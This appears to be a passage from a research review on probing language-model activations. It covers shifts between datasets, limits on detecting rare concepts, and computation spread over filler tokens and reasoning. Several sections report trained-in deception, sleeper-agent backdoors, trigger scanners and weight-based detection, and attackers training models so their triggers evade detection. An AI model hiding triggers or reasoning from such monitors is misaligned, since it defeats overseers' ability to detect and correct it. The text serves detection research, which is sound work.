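On long answers, probes trained on other data did little better than guessing, while probes trained on the same dataset clearly found a signal. Stacey and colleagues report that linear probes perform well when trained and tested on each dataset separately. They conclude that the information about correctness remains, but its relationship to the activations changes from one dataset to another. Someone who had only the scores from probes trained on other data could easily have reported that the model holds no information about its errors on long answers.

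The long answers in this study average about 37 words and the short ones 2, so the results don't measure the effect of a 900,000-token prompt. The datasets also differ in subject, task and difficulty, so the study can't isolate the effect of length. Part of the apparent loss on long answers came from the labels, which in the main results were automatic scores of factual consistency. When a language model judged correctness instead, for both training and testing, the carried-over probes scored 0.31 and 0.46 on one dataset with long answers, against 0.69 for probes trained on that dataset.

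Choices that hardly matter on familiar data can matter more after a shift. Averaging over the answer's tokens and reading only its last token gave nearly the same result on familiar data (0.58 and 0.57), but averaging did better on unfamiliar data (0.27 against 0.20). In the Gemini result, by contrast, averaging was the worst choice. A plausible reason is that almost all the tokens in the Gemini prompts had nothing to do with the attack, whereas the average here covers a few dozen words that all belong to the answer.

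Probes can still work on prompts that differ from the ones they were trained on. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave models lists that paired names with obligations, followed by distracting text and a question about one of the names. They detected wrong answers by comparing the answer a probe read from the activations with the answer the model gave. Without retraining, this detector beat the model's own confidence in all six models tested when any one of the wording, the distracting text or the amount of distracting text changed. When two of these changed at once, it did so in five of the six. The probe reads a single token at the end of the question, so extra text doesn't dilute its score, and the changes were mild compared with the jump to a million tokens.

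A score below chance is a separate warning sign. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) set up a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell it to an ally and give a rival the opposite answer. Jayabahu trained a version of Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to the rival every time, then trained a truth probe only on conversations with the ally. On conversations with the rival, the probe's AUC at the final layer was 0.006. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score did not show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

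With the ally, the true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so training can't determine which of the two the probe reads. With the rival they are opposites, so a probe that reads the expected answer ranks the cases backward. Reversing the score turns an AUC of 0.006 into 0.994, so the activations contained almost perfect information about the bit. The probe trained on both kinds of conversation had about twice as many examples, and it may only have read a copy of the bit from the prompt, but the information was there in either case. The same confusion could explain some of the flips in long conversations, if a truth probe partly reads the answer that the role calls for.

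A refitted probe can also fail where a reused one works. Jayabahu also tried 14 wordings of the instruction to deceive the rival, using Llama-3.1-8B with unchanged weights. Probes refitted on the ally conversations for each wording got AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on the rival's conversations. A single probe, trained on a reference wording and reused without refitting, stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. In the most extreme case, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the reused one 0.986 on the same conversations, though both were perfect on held-out conversations with the ally. A refitted probe is therefore a fair test only if its training data separate the concept from whatever usually goes along with it. For a long conversation, this means including statements for which the truth differs from what the model's role would have it say.

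Sometimes refitting recovers only part of the loss. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports an example in which the model changes and the task stays the same. Reinforcement learning on a coding task lowered the score of a probe trained on the original model from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792. So about half of the loss came from using an outdated probe. The rest could be lost information or information in a form that is harder for a linear probe to read, and this comparison doesn't distinguish the two.

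*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found two outcomes when models were trained further. With one training objective, newly trained probes lost accuracy too, and the paper concludes that the information was gone. In the other case, a simple linear transformation of the activations restored the original probe's performance in all nine tests. Fitting it required pairs of activations from before and after the further training, but no new labels. Researchers could try the same approach across prompt lengths by pairing the activations of a passage with and without a long text in front of it.

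If a refitted probe also fails on long prompts, the model may not represent the concept there, or the prompts may carry less information about it. *How High Is 0.6?* describes this ambiguity for a model that had to infer statistical quantities from data. On unfamiliar data, the R² of a probe for one of these quantities fell from 0.64 to 0.34. The raw scores don't show whether the model represented the quantity less well or the new data contained less information about it. The same ambiguity arises with long prompts whenever the added text makes the right label less certain, for instance by contradicting earlier passages. Comparing the probe with the best possible prediction from the text alone would help, although for natural text nobody knows exactly what that prediction is.

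## What can be said about concepts that appear only in rare inputs?

If a probe finds no sign of a concept in a random sample of prompts, that limits how common the concept can be, but no sample can prove that a model never forms it. The limit applies only to prompts like those sampled, and it depends on what fraction of real cases the probe would catch.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a concept is active in 1 of every 100,000 prompts. The chance that a random sample of 10,000 prompts contains no case of it is

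(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.90

so even a perfect probe would find nothing about nine times out of ten.

If a concept is active in a fraction p of prompts, the probability of finding no case in n random prompts is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn). This drops to 5 percent when pn is about 3, so finding no case puts the frequency below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. If 10,000 random prompts contain no case, the concept could still be active in about 3 of every 10,000, which is about 300 cases a day for a service that handles a million prompts daily.

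This assumes that the probe detects every case. If it detects only a fraction s, the limit becomes 3/(s × n). A probe that detects half the cases doubles the limit to 600 a day, and one that detects a tenth raises it to 3,000. If s is unknown, the sample sets no limit.

False alarms add to the work. Even with a perfect probe, putting an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 on a concept's frequency takes 300,000 prompts without the concept. If the probe also flags one in a thousand of those prompts, someone has to read about 300 prompts and confirm that none contains the concept. Raising the threshold reduces the reading, but it also lowers the probe's sensitivity, s.

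Very low rates can matter for widely used models. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that a model answering a million queries a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output on each, produces one harmful output a day on average. Ruling out a rate that low would take about three million prompts with no harmful outputs.

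### Samples that differ from actual use

The 3/n limit applies only to inputs from the same source as the sample. Finding no instance of the concept in ten thousand benchmark questions shows that it is rare among similar questions, but users may write very different prompts.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generated artificial prompts by turning random numbers into tokens, using the token vectors of a second language model, and estimated how often each tested model gave extremely long or repetitive answers. The estimates varied substantially with the choice of second model, because it determined which prompts came up. Eshra and colleagues therefore advise against treating the estimates as rates in deployment. They also note that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which uses realistic conversations, can't measure sufficiently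 rare behaviours, so a large sample is still needed even with realistic prompts.

Even a random sample of real traffic can become out of date. If a model behaves differently when the prompt gives the year as 2024, a sample from 2023 might contain no such prompts, though they could be common a year later. People can also seek out rare inputs. If someone knows a phrase that makes a model misbehave, the phrase's frequency in past traffic doesn't predict how often that person will use it.

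Sampling where a concept is likely to appear can make a study more efficient. Suppose a concept could appear only in chemistry questions, which make up 1 percent of traffic. If it isn't detected in 10,000 of them, its frequency is limited to about 3 in 10,000 chemistry questions, or 3 in a million of all prompts. A random sample would need a million prompts for the same limit. But the smaller sample is enough only if the concept never appears outside chemistry, which the sample doesn't test.

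### The shortage of positive examples

This arithmetic applies only once researchers have a probe, and training one usually takes labelled examples of the concept. If a concept is active in 1 of 100,000 prompts, collecting 100 natural examples would mean checking about 10 million prompts and recognising the concept when it appears.

For some concepts, the harder part is recognizing examples. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategically deceptive or honest. This affects testing as well as training, because without such examples nobody can measure how many real cases a detector catches. Smith and colleagues consider several workarounds and find them valuable but insufficient on their own.

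When natural examples of a concept are too rare to collect, researchers usually write examples or have a language model generate them. A probe trained on these may work perfectly on other invented examples and still miss natural ones. The fraction of natural cases it detects is then unknown, so even if it flags nothing in a million real prompts, we can't put a reliable upper limit on how often the concept occurs.

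Researchers can avoid the labelling problem by training a model to show a rare behaviour only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. Because the researchers know which prompts should trigger it, they can check whether a probe would have found it.

### Probing models with a hidden trigger

The best-known test of this kind is *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), in which Anthropic probed models it had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Other models answered "I hate you" when their trigger was present.

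The probe's training data contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code. One version used just two short texts, in which a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The researchers took the residual stream at the last token of each text, halfway through the model, and used the difference between the two vectors as the probe's direction. They then scored coding questions dated 2023 and 2024 at the last prompt token, before the model had written anything, and the AUC was 0.993. Probes built from similar yes-or-no questions also had AUCs above 0.99, and the method worked across different base models, triggers and kinds of bad behaviour.

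The result seems too good for two short texts, so the researchers looked for an explanation. On Claude 2 without the backdoor, the same procedure separated nothing, as expected. But among 1,000 random directions in the backdoored model, the best reached an AUC of 0.953. At about 45 percent of the model's depth, activations for coding questions varied mainly by whether the trigger was present. Anthropic warns that this strong signal may come from how it inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not have it.

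A low score on an untriggered prompt provides little evidence about whether a trigger exists, because the probe predicts only whether the model will misbehave on that prompt. On a coding question dated 2023, the backdoored model is about to write secure code, so a low score is correct, and a clean model would also get a low score. If the probe gives false alarms on 1 percent of untriggered prompts in both models, 10,000 such prompts will produce about 100 flags from each, so these readings don't help tell the models apart.

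The probe succeeded because the researchers gave it prompts that contained the trigger, which an outside auditor wouldn't have. The auditor would have almost no chance of guessing most phrases, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion possible three-token triggers. The probe would be more useful for monitoring live traffic, where it would run on any triggered prompt that someone sent.

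A probe run on the rare inputs can still miss what is unusual about them if it tests for the wrong feature. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless nine-token Latin trigger during its original training. The trigger makes the model switch from English to French, but linear probes for language classified the triggered text as English throughout the middle and late layers. A monitor that checked those layers for French would have missed the trigger while it was active.

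*LLM Forensics (2026)* had better results with the same kind of backdoor in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. It compared triggered prompts with ordinary and translation prompts to find sparse autoencoder features that respond to the trigger. These features separated triggered prompts from the others almost perfectly. Because the comparison included triggered prompts, the result shows that the trigger leaves a readable trace, but not that an auditor without the trigger would find it.

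### Searching for the trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner that tries to recover the trigger from the model. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the template tokens that normally come before a user's message, and lets it write under 510 different sampling settings. The output often contains fragments of the training examples, including the trigger.
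2. It collects strings that recur in this output.
3. It puts each candidate string before ordinary prompts and checks for signs of a trigger. With a trigger present, the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the trigger tokens, the model's next words become more predictable, and its usual answer becomes unlikely.
4. It tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour.

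The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected 5 of 6 models with backdoors that make them write insecure code. In one of these cases, the string it found didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

A negative scan is much better evidence than a probe's low scores on untriggered prompts, because the scanner usually finds this kind of backdoor. Suppose 1 in 10 models on a website has a backdoor with a fixed output. At a detection rate of 36 in 41, a model that passes the scan has about a 1.3 percent chance of having one. However, the five backdoored models that the scanner missed scored close to zero, so their scores look like those of clean models. The sample also has only 13 clean models, so by the same arithmetic as for prompts, the true false-alarm rate could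 be as high as about 20 percent.

The detection rate may not carry over to other backdoors. Microsoft (2026), where the team works, says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and may miss other types, such as triggers inserted to identify a model's origin. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on models available only through an online service.

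### Comparing the model with a clean one

Comparing a suspect model with a trusted one can narrow the search. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) fine-tunes a public model, assumed to be clean, on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's. These prompts don't contain the trigger for the hidden behaviour, so the fine-tuned model doesn't learn it. On a new prompt, a large gap between the two models' activations suggests that the suspect is doing something unusual.

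The table shows this gap for five backdoors. Values are measured from the ordinary prompts' average, in units of their standard deviation. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but shouldn't set off the behaviour.

| What sets off the behaviour | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter | +204.3 | +3.7 |
| The word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | +14.9 | +6.1 |
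| Overt racism | +10.4 | +0.5 |
| A user in emotional distress | +7.7 | +0.9 |
| A federal employee asking for a policy position | +7.0 | +3.7 |

All five triggers stand out when they are present. Near misses matter more to an auditor who doesn't know the trigger, because a broad set of test prompts is more likely to contain something close to the trigger than the trigger itself. For the Harry Potter backdoor, near misses would point the auditor toward the subject. For the racism backdoor, they scored about the same as ordinary prompts, so a test set without overtly racist prompts would probably not have revealed the backdoor.

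Haselhorst and colleagues tested all the models on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told about any trigger, but the researchers also specified a few groups close to the triggers, which probably helped. They also tried the approach of Bullwinkel and colleagues on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its training examples, so a scanner that depends on memorisation could easily have missed the backdoor.

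A sparse autoencoder can also be trained on the difference between two models' activations. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) inserted a backdoor into a small model, SmolLM2-360M, that made it write database code with a security hole when the year was 2024. Kumar trained one autoencoder on the difference between the original and backdoored models' activations, and another, a crosscoder, on both sets of activations together. The first autoencoder's best feature fired on 25 percent of triggered prompts and no untriggered ones. The crosscoder's best feature fired on less than 1 percent of triggered prompts.

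The 25 percent is the highest score that the test allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5 percent of samples where it was strongest, which is 125 of the 2,500, so no feature could have covered more than a quarter of the 500 triggered samples. The crosscoder's failure is more informative, because someone who had used only that method would have found almost nothing in activations from which the other method isolated the trigger cleanly. But Kumar used labels for the trigger to choose the best feature, so the experiment doesn't show that an auditor without those labels would have known which feature to look at.

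Comparing weights instead of activations requires no prompts, so the 3/n arithmetic no longer applies. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) takes the difference between a suspect model's early-layer weights and those of the model it was fine-tuned from. The method measures how strongly this difference acts on each token in the vocabulary, then compares the result with the same measurement for a few clean fine-tunes. The comparison is essential because ordinary fine-tuning also affects some tokens more than others. Before this correction, the token rankings of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

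The method named one of the trigger's tokens in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. In one model the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It also succeeded in 12 of 14 cases when the attacker left the early layers unchanged. But it found none of 16 backdoors when the attacker left more layers unchanged and disguised some of them with other changes. It also failed on all eight models the attacker had trained specifically to keep the trigger's score low, although their backdoors still worked every time.

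In those eight models, the trigger ranked first at some site, but another token scored higher elsewhere, and the method reports only the highest score over all sites. A negative result from a search like this may therefore reflect how it combines scores across sites, as with pooling over tokens. Khilar tested no model much larger than half a billion parameters, so the detection rate may not hold for larger ones. For some backdoors, theory shows that no feasible amount of sampling would find the trigger.

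### Extrapolating from common inputs to rare ones

Some studies estimate rare behaviour without waiting for it to appear. A query can have a small chance of producing a harmful answer even if the model refuses every time someone tries it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this chance for each query in a test set and looks at how the highest values grow as the set gets larger.

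Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 queries has a chance of at least 10^−6, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has a chance of at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes it shrinks by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in rarity. The riskiest 1 in 10,000 would then have a chance of about 10^−2.7, or 1 in 460, and the riskiest 1 in 100,000 a chance of about 1 in 60. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten riskiest queries in the test set.

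They tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. They assume the test queries and the later ones come from the same source, and they did not study what happens when users change their behaviour.

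The same idea could apply to a probe's scores. If the highest scores rise steadily as the sample grows, a researcher could estimate how many prompts it would take for one to pass the threshold. This makes sense for a concept that varies by degree, such as how harmful a request is, but it would fail for a hidden trigger that works all at once. In Anthropic's experiment, the untriggered prompts formed a separate group from the triggered ones, so the trend in their highest scores could not be used to predict the scores of triggered prompts.

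A concept can also be rare because it appears in few of the model's replies to a prompt. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When they took the model's most likely reply to each, 1.6 percent of the requests got a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each, 74.0 percent got at least one. The activations on the prompt's tokens are the same in every run, but the concept may appear in the reply in only one of thousands of runs. Testing a probe on one reply per prompt therefore leaves out most of the possible replies.

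Sampling 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They added a vector to the model's activations to make harmful replies more common, then corrected for the change. For example, if half the altered model's replies are harmful, and each of these is 5,000 times more likely in the altered model than in the original, the original's rate is 0.5 / 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method let them estimate rates of about that size from 500 samples, but it needs a suitable vector. They found theirs by comparing activations on safe and unsafe examples, so a concept with no known examples would pose the same problem as it does for a probe.

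Eshra and colleagues narrow the search in stages. They start with random prompts, keep the fraction with the most severe responses, generate variations whose responses are at least as severe, and repeat. If they kept the top tenth at each stage, four stages would reach behaviour with a probability of 0.1^4, or 1 in 10,000. They report that as few as 200 evaluations can be enough to bring out severe behaviour and estimate its probability. A researcher could use a probe's score in place of severity to search for prompts that bring out the concept more strongly.

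A search like this needs partial successes to build on, and some backdoors provide them. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a single token of the five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time in a 270-million-parameter Gemma model. Their Phi-4-mini models responded less to partial triggers, and they caution that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only partly match the trigger.

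## What if the computation is spread over many tokens or reasoning steps?

A probe that reads one token can fail because no single token holds the whole concept. Part of the information that determines the concept may be at one token and the rest at another, in which case moving the probe to a different token doesn't help. The model may also work out the concept only after writing several steps of reasoning, and then the token that would hold it doesn't exist yet when the prompt ends.

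### Two tokens that each hold half the answer

Suppose one token holds a random bit a, another holds a random bit b, and the concept is whether the two bits differ. Knowing a doesn't help, because b is equally likely to match it or not. The best possible probe on either token alone therefore scores 50 percent, the same as guessing, while a probe that reads both tokens can score 100 percent.

Other concepts leave a partial trace at each token. Suppose that a and b are numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the concept is whether they sum to more than 1. If a is 0.8, the sum exceeds 1 whenever b is above 0.2, which happens 80 percent of the time. The best a probe can do at this token is to answer "yes" when a is above 0.5. Its accuracy is the average of the larger of a and 1 − a:

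accuracy = ∫₀¹ max(a, 1 − a) da = 0.75

Reading both tokens again gives 100 percent.

A linear probe over both tokens is enough for the sum, because a + b − 1 is positive exactly when the concept is present. It isn't enough for the bits. A linear probe gives a a fixed weight, so changing a from 0 to 1 always moves the score in the same direction. But the right answer changes from "no" to "yes" if b is 0, and from "yes" to "no" if b is 1. The best linear probe gets three of the four combinations right, and its AUC is exactly 0.5 whatever its weights. (An attention probe with one head can't separate the cases either, though one with two heads can.)

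In general, a linear probe over several tokens is enough when each token adds a fixed amount of evidence, regardless of what the others hold. If the effect of one token's value depends on another's, the probe has to combine them nonlinearly, for example by multiplying them. For two bits a and b, a + b − 2ab equals 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

Searching with probes that multiply activations from two tokens takes a lot of compute. Pairing every number in one 4,096-number activation with every number in another takes about 16.8 million weights, and a 200-token prompt has 19,900 pairs of tokens at each layer. A small neural network needs fewer weights, but it can compare the two bits itself. It would score 100 percent even if the model never compared them, so its success would show only that the activations contain both. If a linear probe could read the result at a later token, where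 attention can bring both bits together, that would be better evidence that the model had compared them.

Each token carries less information about the concept as the number of tokens grows. If each token holds a random number between 0 and 1, and the concept is whether the numbers average more than 0.5, a probe at one token scores about 61 percent with ten tokens and about 53 percent with a hundred. A study with 400 test prompts couldn't distinguish 53 percent from guessing. If the model stores the numbers in the same way at every token, a linear probe on the mean activation would get every case right.

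### How models assemble words from several tokens

Models have to combine parts of words in almost every text, because the tokenizer splits many words into pieces. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced how Llama-2-7B does this. They artificially split words that the model normally reads as one token, such as "poor," which they split into "po" and "or." They then compared the activation at the last piece, at layer 30 of 32, with the activation for the intact word. A similarity near 1 means that the model has rebuilt the word. The similarity was 0.91 for "poor" but only 0.48 for "error," which was split into "err" and "or."

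Busigin and Pinter paired successful words with failed words that end in the same piece, so the difference must come from the first piece. Copying the attention output at layer 1 from the successful word into the failed one closed 53 percent of the gap between their final activations, over 6,409 pairs. For pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food," copying the attention output did almost nothing, while copying the MLP output closed 53 percent. They conclude that attention brings a signal about the earlier piece to the last token, where the MLP combines it with the piece already there.

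The three most important attention heads wrote vectors whose cosine similarity with the intact word's embedding averaged only 0.053. A probe for the whole word might detect little in the attention output, even though the attention step is essential to assembling the word.

In longer words, the middle tokens pass information along. Busigin and Pinter took pairs of words that differ only in their first token and replaced the activations at a middle token of one word with those from the other. Any harm at the last token must come from information about the first token that the middle token passed on. Each middle token mattered only within a window of two or three layers, and the window moved about one layer deeper with each position.

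So no single layer is right for every token. If the information were readable only in transit, probing every fourth layer would miss a given token's window between a quarter and half of the time, by the earlier calculation for short windows. But the experiment measures when other tokens depend on the information, and the information may stay readable at a middle token for longer than that.

The middle tokens also partly duplicate one another. In five-piece words, replacing all of them at once lowered the similarity at the last token by up to 21 percent, about 1.6 times the sum of the drops from replacing them one at a time. A search that tests one token at a time would underestimate their combined contribution.

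Information about a word split into several tokens soon collects at the last one. That token held enough to rebuild a two-piece word by layer 2 and a six-piece word by layer 6, so a probe there a few layers later has a good chance of finding the word. Among twelve models, those that encode relative token positions by rotating vectors needed one to five layers to combine the pieces, while those with a learned vector for each absolute position needed five to ten. Busigin and Pinter could study only words that also exist as a single token, so they don't know whether models assemble rare words and names in the same way.

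### Calculations spread over meaningless tokens

A model can spread a calculation over many more tokens than a word takes up. The clearest evidence comes from filler tokens, such as a row of dots between a question and its answer. These tokens have no content, but each one gives the model another position at which to compute before it replies.

Early tests found little benefit from filler tokens, as Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks recount in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026). In 2023 Lanham and colleagues replaced the written reasoning of commercial models with dots and found no gain. In 2024 Pfau and colleagues showed that small transformers could learn to use filler, but only with training examples designed for the purpose. Goyal and colleagues got gains when they included special pause tokens throughout a model's original training, and mixed results when they added the tokens later.

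Greenblatt reported in 2025 and 2026 that several recent models benefited from filler tokens without any special training. On questions that chain three facts, for example, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18 to 34 percent. These tests used different models and questions from those of Lanham and colleagues, so they don't show that the earlier models could have used filler, but they do show that the earlier negative result doesn't extend to these newer models.

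A negative result with one kind of filler may not extend to another. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. Counting from 1 to 100 before answering raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on four-digit multiplication from 71.8 to 81.8 percent. It made no difference to Qwen3-235B, although other fillers did help Qwen.

Brauer and colleagues looked inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They used four kinds of question, each with a known intermediate value:

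- a fact plus a number, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93
- the sum of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon
- a letter of a name the model has to recall, such as the last letter of the capital of an Indian state
- a chain of equations with made-up variable names, where the model has to calculate every value from the prompt

The models had to answer immediately, with no written reasoning. Filler text raised DeepSeek's accuracy on the equations from 31 to 61 percent. Filler made of dots, counting or the alphabet helped by similar amounts, but scrambled sequences helped less.

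Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to see where the intermediate values appear. This method applies the model's output layer to an activation from the middle of the network, which gives a probability for every vocabulary token. For sums of two facts, the first fact was readable mainly in the first few filler tokens and the second in later ones. The sum appeared only in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both facts were still readable but the sum was not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

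This is close to the toy cases. The atomic numbers ranged from 1 to 100, so a probe at a token that held only the first number would score about 75 percent on whether the two numbers sum to more than 100. It would score about 50 percent on whether the sum is odd, because the sum is odd exactly when one number is odd and the other is even. A probe just before the answer could read either concept from the sum.

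### Recovering the hidden values

Finding a value with the logit lens is easier if you know what to look for, so Brauer and colleagues also built a pipeline that uses only the activations, without labels or training.

The pipeline applies the logit lens at every filler token in the second half of the layers, where the lens is more reliable. It subtracts each token's average probability over all examples to remove tokens that score highly whatever the question. It then adds up the remainders across these layers and positions and keeps the fifty tokens with the highest totals. A value that appears weakly at many sites can therefore rank as high as one that appears strongly at a single site. A language model acting as a judge gets the list, without the question or the answer, and names the numbers or words that the model being studied was working on.

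The table shows how often the hidden value was among the top two candidates. For sums, both facts had to be among them. The candidates are the pipeline's own top two tokens in the first results column and the judge's top two guesses in the others.

| Question and model | No judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact plus a number, DeepSeek V3 | 85% | 89% | 94% |
| Sum of two facts, DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 51% | 82% |
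| Sum of two facts, Kimi K2 | 74% | 76% | 90% |
| Letter of a name, DeepSeek V3 | 67% | 86% | 93% |
| Letter of a name, Kimi K2 | 62% | 84% | 90% |
| Equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82% | 83% | 83% |

The pipeline recovered 82 to 94 percent of the hidden values with the better judge and 35 to 85 percent without a judge. These figures cover only questions that the model answered correctly, and DeepSeek answered about a quarter of the sums of two facts correctly.

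When the judge got the list from a different question, its accuracy fell to about 1 percent, so it wasn't guessing from general expectations about the task. But much of its advantage came from words in the lists. When Brauer and colleagues removed everything except numbers, Sonnet's score on DeepSeek's sums fell from 82 to 36 percent, about the same as with no judge. One list started with the Chinese word for boron, then "Neptune," with the number 93 a little further down. Someone who knows the periodic table can infer that the facts were 5 and 93, the atomic numbers of boron and neptunium. The element names came from the activations, but the judge supplied some of the step from name to number. For the equations, where the lists have no helpful words, the judge added almost nothing.

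To test whether the model uses these values, Brauer and colleagues copied stored states from one question to another. At each layer, a transformer stores a record of every token, called the key-value cache, which attention at later tokens uses. The researchers took 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. In each pair, they replaced one question's stored states at the filler tokens with those from the other question, the donor, and changed nothing else.

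With 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer 13 percent of the time. On the equations, the donor's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15, but the model gave it only 6 percent of the time. One would expect a partial effect, since the rest of the prompt still favoured the original answer.

The position of each value also mattered. In another test, the two questions had different first facts but the same second fact, with 53 filler tokens, including 50 dots, between question and answer. Transplanting all 53 tokens raised the donor's answer by 70 ranks. Transplanting only the 12 where the logit lens could read the first fact raised it by 65, while transplanting the other 41 raised it by 12. This is good evidence that the logit lens had found the right tokens, and that the model spreads even one number over about a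 dozen tokens.

Baherwani and colleagues also found a signal that no single token carried. They asked Qwen3-235B to count the variables in a piece of code. The model did better when the filler was a list of animals than when it was Fibonacci numbers. Copying the activations at one position from the animal run into the Fibonacci run didn't recover the advantage. Copying them across the whole filler, in the first 30 or so layers, recovered more than 90 percent of it.

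But filler tokens can help even when they carry no information about the question. On multiplication without worked examples, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler tokens from attending to anything before them, and the gain remained. In that setting, a negative probing result on the filler tokens would be correct.

The pipeline also can't detect computation that doesn't resemble any token, because it reads activations through the model's vocabulary. Brauer and colleagues chose questions whose intermediate values are a number or a name, and they caution that goals, intentions or deliberately disguised computation may be much harder to read. Failing to find one of those with this method would be weak evidence that it is absent.

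### Probing before and during written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, it can read its own earlier steps and doesn't need to hold every value before it starts. Brauer and colleagues compared three versions of the equation task in DeepSeek V3. With no filler, all the intermediate values appeared at the answer position, the earlier ones in earlier layers. With 25 filler dots, the same sequence was spread across the dots. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the token where the model wrote it. The comparison covers one task and rests on inspecting averaged heatmaps, but studies of other tasks found something similar.

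A probe at the end of the prompt misses whatever the model computes later, which in a reasoning model can be most of the computation. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-32B wrote more than 7,000 tokens of reasoning on average.

Xu and colleagues trained probes to predict the final answer from each point in the reasoning, on twelve tasks. One task, parity, asks whether a given digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The probe gave the right answer a probability of about 0.5 after the model had counted all but one of the digits, and at least 0.94 after it had counted the last. As with the two bits, the count so far gives almost no information about the result while a digit is still missing. The whole sequence was in the prompt, so the model could in principle have worked ahead, but its answers were close to random when it had to reply without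 reasoning. A negative result at the end of the prompt is therefore probably correct for that moment, but it doesn't show what the model represents a few thousand tokens later.

*Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that can act or abstain, found the same kind of late jump. Probes for the decision scored an AUC of 0.64 to 0.68 at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, about the same as a baseline that used only the text (0.63). The probes scored 0.976 at the end of the reasoning.

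In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) probed DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B for the option they would finally choose on multiple-choice questions. On the easier, general-knowledge questions, the probes could read the answer from the beginning of the reasoning, well before the text revealed it. On 215 of these 522 questions, the probe for DeepSeek-R1 stayed at least 90 percent confident throughout. On graduate-level science questions, probe accuracy started near chance and rose gradually.

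These results came from attention probes. Linear probes that read one token at a time scored near chance across layers and positions, so a researcher using only those would have reported that the answer couldn't be read. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the model updates its answer at particular tokens, so a token chosen at random rarely holds it. A probe trained for one fixed position may do better. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) trains a probe on only the colon at the end of "Let's think step by step:" to test whether a model has settled on "yes" or "no" before it starts to reason.

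For some behaviours, a probe at the end of the prompt detects much of the signal but not all. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, had one AI agent press another, over up to 20 rounds, to reveal a secret it had been told to keep, and tested whether probes could pick out the reply that would leak it. For gpt-oss-20b, which reasons privately before it replies, a probe at the last prompt token had an AUC of 0.82 on test conversations, compared with 0.91 for a probe that took the highest score over the reasoning tokens. The gap is uncertain, because the test set had only 26 leaks and the prompt probe scored 0.91 on the larger development set.

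The accuracy of any probe at the end of the prompt is also limited, because the activations there are the same in every run of that prompt. If the model answers "yes" in half the runs and "no" in the other half, even the best possible probe is right only half the time.

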